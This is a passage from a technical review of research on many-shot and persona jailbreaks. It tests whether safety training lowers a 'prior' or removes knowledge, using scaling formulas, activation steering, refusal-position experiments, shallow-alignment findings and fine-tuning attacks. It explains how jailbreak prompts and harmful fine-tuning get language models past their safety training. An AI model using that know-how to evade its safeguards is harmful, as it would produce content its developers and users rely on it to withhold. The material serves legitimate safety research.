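C sets the starting level, α sets the speed of the decline, and K is a floor that no number of examples can lower. The same form fitted harmless tasks, such as trivia and common-sense questions, which suggests that many-shot jailbreaks use the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised C but did not reduce α. If α were 0.5 and K zero, doubling C would quadruple the number of examples needed to reach the same level. Even training the model to refuse prompts with up to ten harmful examples only delayed the effect.

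Under the two-mode formula, −log P falls exponentially, rather than as a power law, once the harmful mode dominates. In the case above, it is 0.006 after 40 examples and about 0.00000004 after 80. A power law with an exponent of 0.5 and no floor would reduce it by only 29% from 40 to 80 examples.

A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that the researchers averaged over many questions. If −log P fell exponentially on each question but at very different rates, the slowest questions would dominate the average, which could then look like a power law. Plotting the questions separately would test this. Anil and colleagues show in a simplified model that power laws can also come from induction heads, parts of a Transformer that find an earlier passage similar to the current one and copy what followed it. They did not test whether real models produce the curves this way.

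### Later models

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger and more recent models resist many-shot jailbreak prompts better, though the number of examples still matters. With 256 examples, the attack success rate was 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. On the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 22.0% with 32 examples to 39.5% with 256. The log-odds of success therefore rose by only 0.84 nats, or less than 0.004 nats per additional example. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate peaked at 63.5% with 64 examples and then fell, which cannot happen under any formula in which every harmful example adds evidence.

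Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, tested newer models that accept both images and text, using up to 12 examples. Their success rates start high because they had also altered the test requests themselves to get past refusals, so they say little about how often these models comply with plain requests. The change from one row of examples to the next is more informative. These are the results for the text version of the test:

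| Model | No examples | 4 | 8 | 12 | Log-odds added by each four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.8% | 29.2% | 35.7% | 46.9% | 1.22, 0.30, 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.3% | 37.6% | 40.1% | 50.5% | 0.92, 0.11, 0.42 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.5% | 43.5% | 53.1% | 61.7% | 1.03, 0.38, 0.35 |

If the success rate tracks the probability of the harmful mode and each example provides equal evidence, the three numbers in the last column should be equal. Instead, the first four examples added the most in all 21 combinations of model and test version. The idea that each example counts for less than the one before doesn't fit perfectly either, because the last four examples added more than the middle four in 10 of the 21 combinations, although some of those differences are small enough to be noise.

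### A formula with a discount

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, built the diminishing returns into the formula. They also added a second way of influencing the model, activation steering, which changes behaviour by adding a direction to the model's internal activations. To find the direction, they averaged the activations for answers that match a persona, averaged those for answers that do not, and subtracted one from the other. Their formula for the log-odds of the persona is

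log-odds = a · m + b + γ · N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, and m is the strength of the steering. The constant a converts steering strength into log-odds, b is the prior log-odds, γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α is the discount. When α is 0, this is the two-mode formula with steering added, and when α is 0.5, evidence grows with the square root of N. (This α is a fitted constant in the log-odds, so it need not equal the exponent in the power law for −log P.)

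One equation in the paper seems to imply the opposite, that examples lower the probability of the persona. But the appendix uses the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^x), which falls as x rises, and with that function the equations agree.

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover point, the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

N* = [−(a · m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With starting log-odds b of −6.91, γ of 0.3 and α of 0.5, N* is about 530 without steering. Steering 2 nats away from the persona lowers the starting log-odds to −8.91 and raises N* to about 880.

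Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas that post-training suppresses: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each dataset has 1,000 statements, and the model answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it would say them. "Yes" matches the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model can't score well by always answering "Yes". The prompts contained between 0 and 128 examples. For each number of examples and steering strength, they averaged the results over 100 random sequences.

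On Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions for held-out data correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and its predicted crossover points correlated at 0.97 with the real ones. Results were similar on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, although the correlation for Qwen's crossover points was lower, at 0.91. Llama-3.1-70B also followed the formula closely but adopted the personas after only a few examples. The formula also did well on a harmless task where the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial news.

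This is the best quantitative result for the posterior reading of many-shot prompts, but it supports less than the correlations suggest. The researchers tested the formula on steering strengths they had left out of the fit, many of them only 0.1 away from strengths they had included. The result therefore does not show that one could fit the formula to short prompts and predict behavior on long ones, as Arora and colleagues did on synthetic data. The formula also fits averages better than individual prompts, which recalls Chlon and colleagues' claim that models are Bayesian only on average. Finally, the model chose between "Yes" and "No", which is much simpler than deciding whether to refuse a request and then writing a long answer.

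The effects of steering and examples add up in log-odds, which is the more interesting finding. The same steering changes the probability a lot near the crossover and hardly at all far from it, yet a constant shift in log-odds describes both. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this shift as a change in the prior, since steering acts regardless of the input, but many mechanisms would give the same pattern. If steering and examples both push the activations along one direction, and the output is an S-shaped function of the position along it, their effects will add up in log-odds whether or not that position represents a belief. The pattern also failed under very strong steering, which pushed the answers towards 50%, and in one model, phi-4-mini, where steering had no clear effect.

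### Where does the discount come from?

Bayes' rule does not supply α. Bigelow and colleagues first assume that the safe mode's log-likelihood falls by the same amount with each example, which would make the evidence grow in proportion to N. They then multiply by a discount because earlier studies, including the one by Anil and colleagues, had found power laws. If the nth example contributes A/n^α, adding up N of them gives approximately

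A/(1−α) · N^(1−α)

With γ = 0.3 and α = 0.5, the first example adds 0.3 nats and the hundredth adds 0.015. An exact Bayesian who treats the examples as independent would give both the same weight.

The discount first appeared in a formula by Wurgaft and colleagues, where N is the number of training steps. Under power-law learning, an ideal Bayesian would need a number of updates proportional to N^(1−α) to reduce the loss as much as the network did in N steps. The discount makes sense for a network that learns less from its data than it could. Applied to a prompt, it means that the model doesn't use all the evidence in the prompt's examples.

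*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses the same kind of formula for a harmless task, in which a model has to infer the structure of a graph from its context. It offers a more Bayesian justification for the diminishing returns, attributing them to correlated observations. Ten reports of the same event, for example, should count for less than ten independent reports. If this explanation is right, the discount should be larger when the examples overlap more and should disappear when they are independent given the latent variable. An α that stays the same whatever the overlap would rule the explanation out. Researchers could check this on harmless tasks such as the one with swapped sentiment labels.

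The tempered inference that Ujváry and colleagues describe would not explain why later examples count for less than earlier ones, because it weakens every example equally.

The prior log-odds are also a fitted constant. *Belief or Circuitry?* proposes that they fall as a hypothesis becomes more complex, using the same complexity measure and penalty for every hypothesis. If this worked for personas, it would be stronger evidence than the present fits, because one could predict the crossover for a new persona without first measuring its curve.

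### Two modes, or two kinds of prompt?

Zhang and colleagues derive the two-mode model for refusals. They allow for the possibility that either mode sometimes produces a harmful response:

success rate = p_s + (p_h − p_s) · p(h | x)

where p_s and p_h are the chances of a harmful response in the safe and harmful modes. They predict that success will rise with the number of harmful examples and with their share of all examples, among other features of the prompt. All of these trends appeared in their experiments. Most theories of in-context learning would predict the same directions, however, so the important question is whether the sizes are right.

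To test the effect sizes, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to some of their measurements and predicted the others with an average error of 3.07 percentage points. The forecast is useful, but the fitted curve differs from the one derived from Bayes' rule. In the derived curve, each harmful example adds evidence and each harmless example subtracts some. The fitted curve has separate terms for the number of harmful examples and their share, as an ordinary logistic regression would.

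Their published figures allow a rough check of the derived formula. GPT-5.4's success rate was 10.8% with no examples. With eight examples in the text version, it was 12.2% when two were harmful, 28.6% when four were, 34.8% when six were and 35.7% when all were. If the success rate equals the probability of the harmful mode, the figures for zero, two and eight harmful examples imply that each harmful example adds 0.19 nats to the log odds of that mode and each harmless one subtracts 0.04. The formula then predicts 18% for four harmful examples and 26% for six, which is 9 to 11 points too low. A square-root discount barely changes this. The same calculation underpredicts the rates for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B by 5 to 7 points.

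Zhang and colleagues also looked for the two modes inside Qwen3-VL-8B. They recorded its activations while it responded to prompts with different sets of examples, reduced them to fewer dimensions, and fitted one to four bell-shaped clusters. They compared the fits by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which falls as the fit gets closer and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better.

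| Clusters | BIC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100,988.35 |
| 2 | 96,812.74 |
| 3 | 100,323.18 |
| 4 | 104,936.12 |

Two clusters clearly fit best, but they need not be modes that the model infers. The prompts differed in their examples, and a network's activations reflect the text it has just processed, so two kinds of prompts could produce two clusters even if the network inferred nothing from them. The activations also came from the responses, and the text of a refusal is very different from that of a compliant answer. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a statistical method for choosing the number of clusters, and its use here isn't evidence that the network follows Bayes' rule.

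If a network gives the harmful mode a probability of 0.5, its state before it starts to answer should be intermediate and should shift gradually as examples are added to the prompt, so a posterior over two modes would not necessarily show up as two clusters. Chen and colleagues observed something closer to this gradual shift when they gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt. The activations lay among those for other harmful requests after one example and among those for harmless requests after 16, with the activations for 2, 4 and 8 examples in order between them.

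In the two-mode model, the latent variable is the assistant's character, and the assistant complies even though the request is harmful. The drift towards harmless requests suggests instead that the language model stops representing the request as harmful. But Chen and colleagues chose their axes to separate harmful from harmless requests, so their plots would not show a change in the assistant's character unless it also moved the request along those axes.

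### Harmless examples and refusals as counter-evidence

If harmful examples are evidence for the harmful mode, harmless examples and refusals should be evidence against it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, prompts with four harmful and four harmless examples succeeded less often than prompts with the four harmful ones alone, by 0.6 to 10.9 percentage points across all 21 combinations of model and test version. This is the predicted direction, although harmless examples had a much smaller effect than harmful ones.

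Adding eight harmless examples to every prompt as a defence lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on general benchmarks from 72.1 to 70.4, and the larger Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's from 79.1 to 76.8. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a separate detector to estimate the risk of each prompt. Their defence leaves low-risk prompts unchanged, adds harmless examples to uncertain ones, and can refuse the most dangerous. On the text version of one benchmark, it cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B from 53.1% to 24.4%, while the general score fell only to 71.5. Some of that improvement may come from the detector's refusals, which do not depend on a posterior inside the model.

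Refusals used as examples have more surprising effects. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* combined three examples with two kinds of safety instruction. A role prompt tells the model that it is a safe assistant, and a task prompt tells it that its task is to give safe answers. The examples were either ordinary questions with helpful answers or harmful requests with refusals. The researchers tested these prompts against six known jailbreak types and measured how many responses were safe.

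According to the paper, examples strengthen role prompts by about 2 percentage points through Bayesian updating and weaken task prompts by 7 to 9 points by drawing attention away from the instructions. These averages are not comparable because only the task-prompt averages include a reasoning model that became much less safe with examples. With all five models included, the changes for role prompts on the same benchmark are +0.1 points for ordinary examples and −0.9 for refusals. Across four benchmarks, the average change was negative for both kinds of instruction, but it varied a lot between models.

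Seeing a few refusals in the prompt should never make a Bayesian model more likely to choose the harmful mode. Yet adding them to the task prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of safe responses from 93.1% to 82.4%, a drop of about 1.1 nats in log-odds. The paper explains the improvements by Bayes' rule and the deterioration by attention, and together these explanations could fit almost any result. A defender of the Bayesian account could say that a list of refusals suggests some other kind of text, but would again have to specify which kind before seeing the results.

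The position of a refusal also matters. Chen and colleagues added a single example of a refusal to many-shot prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, which had a success rate of 63.5% without it:

| Position of the refusal | Success rate | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | −0.23 |
| Middle of the harmful examples | 42.5% | −0.86 |
| After the real request | 4.2% | −3.68 |

Independent pieces of evidence should add up to the same total in any order, but a refusal in the middle has nearly four times the effect of one at the start, even though both come before the request. The last row is not a fair test, because the prompt then ends with a refusal and the model no longer has to respond directly to the request. The small effect at the start agrees with an earlier result from Anil and colleagues, where putting refusals before 205 harmful examples lowered the success rate on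 Claude 2.0 from 61% to 54%, a drop of 0.29 nats in log-odds. Warning text before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%.

A Bayesian model can give recent examples more weight if it allows the assistant's mode to change during the conversation. This is a reasonable assumption about real transcripts, but it replaces the simple sum with a different formula, which nobody has fitted to these data.

### Examples as a small training step

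Chen and colleagues explain the drift in activations without a posterior. In their view, harmful examples in the prompt change the model's behaviour much as brief fine-tuning on them would, although the weights stay the same. A refusal then works like a training step in the opposite direction.

The mathematics comes from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. A Transformer layer first uses attention to combine the current token with its context, and then passes the result through a small neural network whose first step multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Let A(x) be the output of attention without the context, and A(C, x) its output with the context. The effect of the context is the same as that of leaving it out and changing the weights by

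ΔW = W · [A(C, x) − A(x)] · A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

For example, suppose W, A(x) and A(C, x) are the single numbers 2, 3 and 4. With the context, the product is 2 × 4 = 8. The formula changes the weight by 2 × 1 × 3/9, or about 0.667. Without the context, the new weight gives 2.667 × 3, which is also 8. Dherin and colleagues found that the two computations agreed to about one part in a million in a ten-layer Transformer.

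This result can be trivially true, like the mixture formula when the latent variable is the complete text. It holds for any context and any weights, including those of an untrained network. As Dherin and colleagues acknowledge, any series of additive changes to the weights can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen loss. The evidence that the changes resemble useful training comes from their experiments on Transformers trained to do linear regression. The implied changes pointed in similar directions to those from real fine-tuning on the same examples, and reduced the error about as fast. Nobody has shown the same for harmful requests in a large language model.

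Chen and colleagues' derivation does not explain why more examples have a greater effect. Their formula for the shift in activations divides the sum over N examples by N, so a hundred similar examples would have about the same effect as one, unless the step size also grows with N. They also simply add the effects of harmful examples and refusals. Like the two-mode formula, this gives the same result in any order, so the position effect in their data counts against both accounts in their simplest forms.

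The two accounts predict different curves if the training account is made specific. Suppose each example moves a single number inside the model, the log-odds of complying, by one gradient step that reduces the log loss. Each step is proportional to the probability the model gives to refusing, so examples have little effect once the model is likely to comply. If the log-odds start at −6.91 and the step size is 0.3, the probability of complying passes one half after about 26 examples, close to the 23 predicted by the two-mode Bayesian formula. But reaching 99% takes about 370 examples, compared with 39 under that formula.

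At the upper end of the curve, this training model predicts that −log P falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law. It therefore matches the shape in Anil and colleagues' results better than the two-mode formula with fixed evidence does, at least for their averages. It fits less well at the lower end, where it predicts nearly equal steps. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the first four examples add more than the next four, even though GPT-5.4 still complies less than half of the time.

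## Does safety training change the prior or the knowledge beneath it?

If jailbreaks work through inference, safety training must leave the refused behaviour in the model and only make it less probable. In the two-mode formula, training would lower the prior of the harmful mode, and enough evidence in the prompt could outweigh the lower prior. Training might instead damage the model's knowledge of how harmful answers continue. A prompt could then put the model firmly in the harmful mode without getting a useful answer.

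### A formula with separate terms for prior and knowledge

The formula that Arora and colleagues fitted to the synthetic GINC data can tell these two possibilities apart. If a prompt contains n examples of one behaviour, the model's probability for the next example is

P(next example) = [ρ₊ · P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ · P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊ · P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ · P₋^(Kn)]

The formula is the posterior predictive for a prompt whose examples are all equally informative. In it, ρ₊ is the prior of the behaviour and ρ₋ is the prior of everything else. P₊ is the probability of an example under the behaviour and represents the model's knowledge of that behaviour, while P₋ is the example's probability under everything else. K is a fitted "efficiency coefficient". Each example multiplies the odds of the behaviour by (P₊/P₋)^K, and the prediction rises towards P₊.

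Suppose that P₋ is 0.3 and K is 1:

| | Prior | P₊ | Examples until the behaviour is more likely than not | Limit of the next example's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01 | 0.6 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Training lowers the prior | 0.0001 | 0.6 | 14 | 0.6 |
| Training damages the knowledge | 0.01 | 0.35 | 30 | 0.35 |

A lower prior only delays the rise. Damaged knowledge makes it slower and lowers the ceiling.

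For an exact Bayesian, the ratio of P₊ to P₋ already fixes how much each example counts, so the coefficient K would be 1. Arora and colleagues added K because models process text token by token and some examples are more informative than others. This is partly justified. On GINC they scored only the last token of each example, although the earlier tokens also carry evidence, and K did tend to rise with the length of the examples. But with K free to vary, the formula no longer predicts how fast a model should learn. In the first row of the table, a K of 0.5 would also move the crossover from 7 examples to 14 and make the curve half as steep, so in noisy data a change in K could be mistaken for a change in the prior. K is also the same for every example, so the formula can't represent the diminishing returns seen in many-shot prompts.

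### Training on known sources

Arora and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks with 1 to 16 layers on GINC's five sources. They measured each formula's error as the root-mean-square error divided by the average probability. Extrapolated from the first 5% of each curve, the Bayesian formula had an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for a power law and 0.081 for a logistic curve. When they fitted the whole curve, the logistic did slightly better than the Bayesian formula, with an error of 0.0268 against 0.0279. A version of the Bayesian formula with a separate likelihood for every pair of sources extrapolated worst, with an error of 0.182, so the Bayesian formula's accuracy in extrapolation depends on having few parameters.

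They then imitated safety training by supervised fine-tuning of the networks on one of the five sources. Small amounts of fine-tuning strongly shifted the fitted prior towards that source without much change in the networks' knowledge of the others. Larger amounts also reduced that knowledge. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before the prior moved.

Preference training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred texts relative to rejected ones, had a different effect. It changed P₊ for all five sources, and even lowered it for the preferred one. Every formula fitted worse as training went on, with an average error of about 0.085, roughly three times the error before training. The fitted parameters are therefore weaker evidence here, but they do not support the idea that preference training changes only the prior.

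### Real models

The next tests covered seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The prompts came from two reasoning benchmarks, three personality tests and a set of harmful requests. The Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.163, the power law 0.168 and the logistic curve 0.160. The logistic curve's small lead over the Bayesian formula was statistically significant, but most other differences between formulas were not. The logistic curve's success is another sign of diminishing returns, because its input is the logarithm of the number of examples, so going from 10 to 20 examples counts as much as going from 100 to 200.

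Arora and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning lowered the fitted prior of the harmful behaviours, but with enough examples the posterior still approached its maximum. They conclude that this training changes the model's prior over tasks but not its knowledge of them, perhaps because it uses much less computation than pre-training. Anil and colleagues' results on many-shot jailbreaks are consistent with this, since safety training raised the starting level of their power law but did not slow its fall.

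The curves start lower after training but still climb, which is decent evidence that the behaviour survives training and weaker evidence that training changed a prior. The conclusion about the prior comes from one pair of models and from a formula that a non-Bayesian curve slightly outperforms. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. The tuned model also generally learned better from examples than the base model, except on the harmful requests, so training may have changed more than the prior on those requests.

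### Reward training as a Bayesian update

There is a theoretical reason to expect a lower prior. As Korbak and colleagues showed, the best solution to reward training with a penalty is a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. To derive this, let q be the trained model's distribution, p₀ the base model's and r the reward. The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence of q from p₀. Writing the divergence out as an average of log q − log p₀ gives

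objective = −β · average of log [q(y | x) / (p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The average is over answers y drawn from q. Dividing p₀ · exp(r/β) by its sum over all answers, Z(x), turns it into a probability distribution, p*. The objective becomes

objective = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(q ‖ p*), where p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The first term does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals p*, so p* is the best solution.

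For example, let β be 0.1, and let the reward be 1 for refusals and 0 for harmful answers. The update multiplies the odds of refusing by e^10, or about 22,000. A base model that gives a harmful answer 70% of the time would then do so about 0.01% of the time. If the reward gap is the same for every prompt, the log-odds of a harmful answer always fall by 10 nats, just as they would under a lower prior. If each example raises those log-odds by 0.3 nats, about 33 more examples would cancel the drop. Harmful answers with equal rewards also keep their relative probabilities, so the knowledge beneath the prior stays intact.

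Real training departs from this solution in several ways. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best solution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, which is not a Bayesian update. The network may also be unable to represent p*, and the reward model only approximates what people want. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), penalties in practice often change little compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence from the base model. They can raise the reward model's score at the same divergence, but they don't bring the answers any closer to what people want.

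The formula also covers only finite rewards. Korbak and colleagues describe an alternative in which developers take the base model's distribution and set the probability of every text with a forbidden property to zero. No evidence in a prompt could then raise that probability above zero.

### Theorems about unavoidable jailbreaks

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, set out to prove that anything short of complete removal leaves a model open to jailbreaks. They score sentences from −1 (bad) to +1 (good), and split the model's distribution into an ill-behaved part with weight p(h) and a well-behaved part with the remaining weight. The theorem has two conditions. The ill-behaved part must have a negative average score, at most γ, after every prompt. And in text drawn from that part, each further sentence must add more than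 w nats of evidence for it on average, however long the text already is. Some prompt with a length of

[log(1/p(h)) + log(1/ε) + log 4] / w

sentences then brings the model's average score below γ + ε. If p(h) is one in a million, w is 5 and ε is 0.1, four sentences are enough. Making the prior a thousand times smaller adds only 1.4 sentences to the bound, because the prior enters through its logarithm.

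The paper's abstract summarises this as a result about any behaviour with a non-zero probability, within the limits of the framework. Those limits exclude, for example, a model that writes a bad sentence 1% of the time, independently of everything before it. No prompt can raise that probability above 1%. The theorem does not apply to this model because no part of its distribution stays bad from one sentence to the next. Any distribution can be split in two, but the theorem depends on the assumption that one part is persistently bad and remains easy to tell from the other.

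The proof builds its prompt by sampling from the ill-behaved part, which nobody can isolate in a real model, so Wolf and colleagues substituted a version of Llama 2 13B chat fine-tuned to show a negative trait. When they gave the ordinary chat model text from the fine-tuned one, its behaviour approached the fine-tuned model's after about three sentences, close to the length they estimated from the formula. But the traits they tested concerned agreeableness and views on immigration, not refusals. They also used the chat model as the well-behaved part when estimating w, and as the whole mixture when testing convergence. In theory, as the prompt grows, the well-behaved part should remain distant from the ill-behaved part while the mixture moves closer to it, so the chat model can only be a rough approximation of at least one of them.

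Wolf and colleagues' estimate of w was five times as large for the chat model as for the pretrained one. They conjecture that reward training makes bad behaviour less likely but also easier to distinguish, so each sentence provides stronger evidence. If so, training changes the likelihoods as well as the prior.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, argue for a similar conclusion without any inference about modes. They separate what a prompt is about from how it asks, and let an attacker change only the wording. The attacker can move the model's distribution over answers by at most a distance ε, and succeeds if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a threshold. They prove that

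chance of finding a jailbreak ≥ 1 − γ_s · (1 − Φ)

Φ lies between 0 and 1, and rises with the attacker's reach and with the number of possible harmful answers relative to safe ones. γ_s is the highest density of trained models in the region beyond the attacker's reach, compared with an even spread over all possible distributions. When Φ is 0.99, the bound is 99% if γ_s is 1 and zero if γ_s is 100. Good safety training should make γ_s large, and if it concentrates models strongly enough beyond the attacker's reach, the theorem no longer shows that jailbreaks are unavoidable.

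Su and colleagues also assume that training does not eliminate the harmful answers learned in pre-training. They attribute this to the penalty term, because p* gives a positive probability to every answer that p₀ does. This is true but proves little by itself, since the standard final step of a language model never gives any token exactly zero probability. The important questions are how small the probabilities are and how much a prompt can raise them.

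The proposed remedy changes the prior in the reward formula. For harmful prompts, the reference model in the penalty term is given the request with an added instruction to answer safely. Across a range of attacks on one benchmark, this lowered the average success rate from 42.0% with ordinary DPO to 37.0%, while a helpfulness score fell from 6.8 to 6.6. The attack success rate fell, as the formula predicts, but most of it remained.

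### Safety in the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their base models at each position of a harmful answer and found that the two differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. Base models also became much safer when their answers began with a refusal. With the most effective of five refusal openings, the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the base Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the base Gemma-7B.

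A change of prior would produce this pattern. Suppose the base model gives the harmful mode a probability of 0.5 and the chat model gives it 0.001. Their predictions for the first token will differ sharply. If the opening of a harmful answer provides 10 nats of evidence for that mode, the probabilities rise to 0.99995 and 0.957, and from then on the two models predict nearly the same text.

Other measurements by Qi and colleagues fit the posterior account less well. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when an answer already began with five tokens of harmful text, and 57.0% of the time when it began with 40. Forty tokens should leave almost no doubt that the answer is in the harmful mode, so the account works only if that mode itself produces a harmful continuation little more than half of the time.

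The optimal reward-trained model would also behave differently from these chat models. Suppose the reward model gives its highest score to an answer that starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. With the numbers used earlier, training should multiply the odds of turning back by 22,000, so even if the base model did so only once in a thousand cases, the optimal model would do so 96% of the time. Qi and colleagues explain that real training falls short of this because the reward applies to answers the model generates itself. A model that nearly always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one.

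Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a further reason that also covers supervised training. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict the rest, so training has little to correct in the later tokens. They prove that if the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those tokens is smaller than C · √(2ε), where C is a constant. At ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.14 · C. But they regard probabilities of around 0.5 as high for ordinary language, and at ε = 0.5 the bound is C, which implies no reduction. The theorem therefore explains the direction of the effect better than its size. It is also compatible with the posterior reading, since a model that has inferred a refusing writer would confidently predict the rest of a refusal. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The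 Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the concentration in early tokens to the structure of the training loss, in which early tokens influence all later predictions. That would apply to any training on text, not only safety training.

### Training that goes deeper

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat further on ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, many of which began harmfully and then turned into a refusal. The new model continued harmfully 2.8% of the time after five tokens of harmful text and 4.5% of the time after 40. Its score on a test of general usefulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. A lower prior alone could hardly make the model this resistant, because the harmful opening would outweigh it. The model must have learned something new about what follows such an opening, which in the Bayesian account means a different likelihood or a chance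 of switching modes partway through an answer.

Later papers report similar changes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that its staged method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports that their difference from the base model stays high throughout the response on safety data but low on general data. Shallow training remains common, however. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) describes current models as changed almost exclusively over the first few tokens. Its own method has the model write an assessment and a decision before it responds, and after the decision the trained and untrained models gradually become alike again.

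Signs of safety training may persist inside the network even when the output no longer shows them. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers. The activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text more clearly the further the answer had gone. A model can therefore represent a text as harmful while continuing it. This fits a harmful mode in which the assistant complies even though the request is harmful better than it fits the drift towards harmless requests that Chen and colleagues observed in many-shot prompts.

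### Removing the knowledge

Training a model to refuse more deeply can still leave its harmful knowledge in place. One way to check is to fine-tune the model on harmful data and see how quickly the behaviour returns. In Qi and colleagues' tests, six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The model could hardly have learned that much from 100 examples, so it must already have had most of the ability. Their model with deeper refusals was still vulnerable to such fine-tuning, though often less so.

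In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed documents related to dual-use biology. Their stronger filter took out 8.4% of the pre-training documents. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of dual-use biology text, whereas fine-tuning can undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The result matches one of Xie and colleagues' tests on GINC, where prompts could not select a concept that was absent from training. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when the prompt supplied it, so filtering does not stop a model from complying.

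Removing knowledge after ordinary pre-training is harder, because, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explains, models are not organised in a way that makes single capabilities easy to extract. Two methods from late 2026 deal with this by changing how or where a model stores the knowledge:

- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated normal pre-training on filtered data with steps that actively worsened the model's predictions of medical text, their test case. At 1 billion parameters, fine-tuning needed more than 20 times as many tokens to restore the predictions of an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone.
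- *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into separate parts of the network, called experts, and cuts them out before release. The remaining model matched the best of nine existing methods at removing the knowledge, and was the only one from which it stayed removed after further fine-tuning.

Where such methods succeed, the refused ability is no longer in the model. A prompt might still get the model to comply, but the content of its answer would have to come from somewhere else. Fine-tuning tests cannot show how the model's tendency to comply has changed, but Arora and colleagues' formula could. O'Brien and colleagues have released both filtered and unfiltered models, so researchers could fit learning curves to each. If filtering removes knowledge and leaves the prior unchanged, P₊ should fall on the filtered topics while ρ₊ stays the same.

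## Can inference about character explain jailbreaks that contain no examples?

In a many-shot prompt, the example exchanges are the evidence, but many other jailbreaks contain no examples. Some give the model a character to play, some put the request inside a story or a professional setting, and some add a meaningless string of text. The posterior reading explains these only if the prompt changes the model's inference about who is answering, and the inferred speaker would write the harmful answer.

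In principle, a one-sentence description of a character could be enough to jailbreak a model. Suppose safety training has left a compliant speaker with a probability of 0.001, and a description of a ruthless character is 5,000 times as likely in text where such a speaker answers as in text where a cautious one does. The posterior probability of the compliant speaker is then 0.83. The description adds 8.5 nats to the log-odds, about as much as 28 example exchanges that add 0.3 nats each. But the 5,000 figure is invented, so evidence for the account has to come from how models generalise and from their activations.

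### The speaker as a latent variable

In 2022, Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that predicting text well requires inferring something about the beliefs and goals of whoever wrote it. In the essay *Simulators*, published the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus distinguished a model from the characters it writes, comparing the model to a simulation engine and the characters to what the engine runs.

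Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds illustrated the idea in 2023 with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object at the start and answers every question about it, but a model can generate the words "I have thought of an object" without having selected one. If the user gives up, asks for the object and regenerates the reply several times, the model may name a different object each time, always one consistent with its earlier answers. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely objects and each answer rules out half of those left. After eight answers about four remain, and the model names one at random. On this view, character works the same way, because the conversation so far allows a range of speakers and each new piece of text narrows that range.

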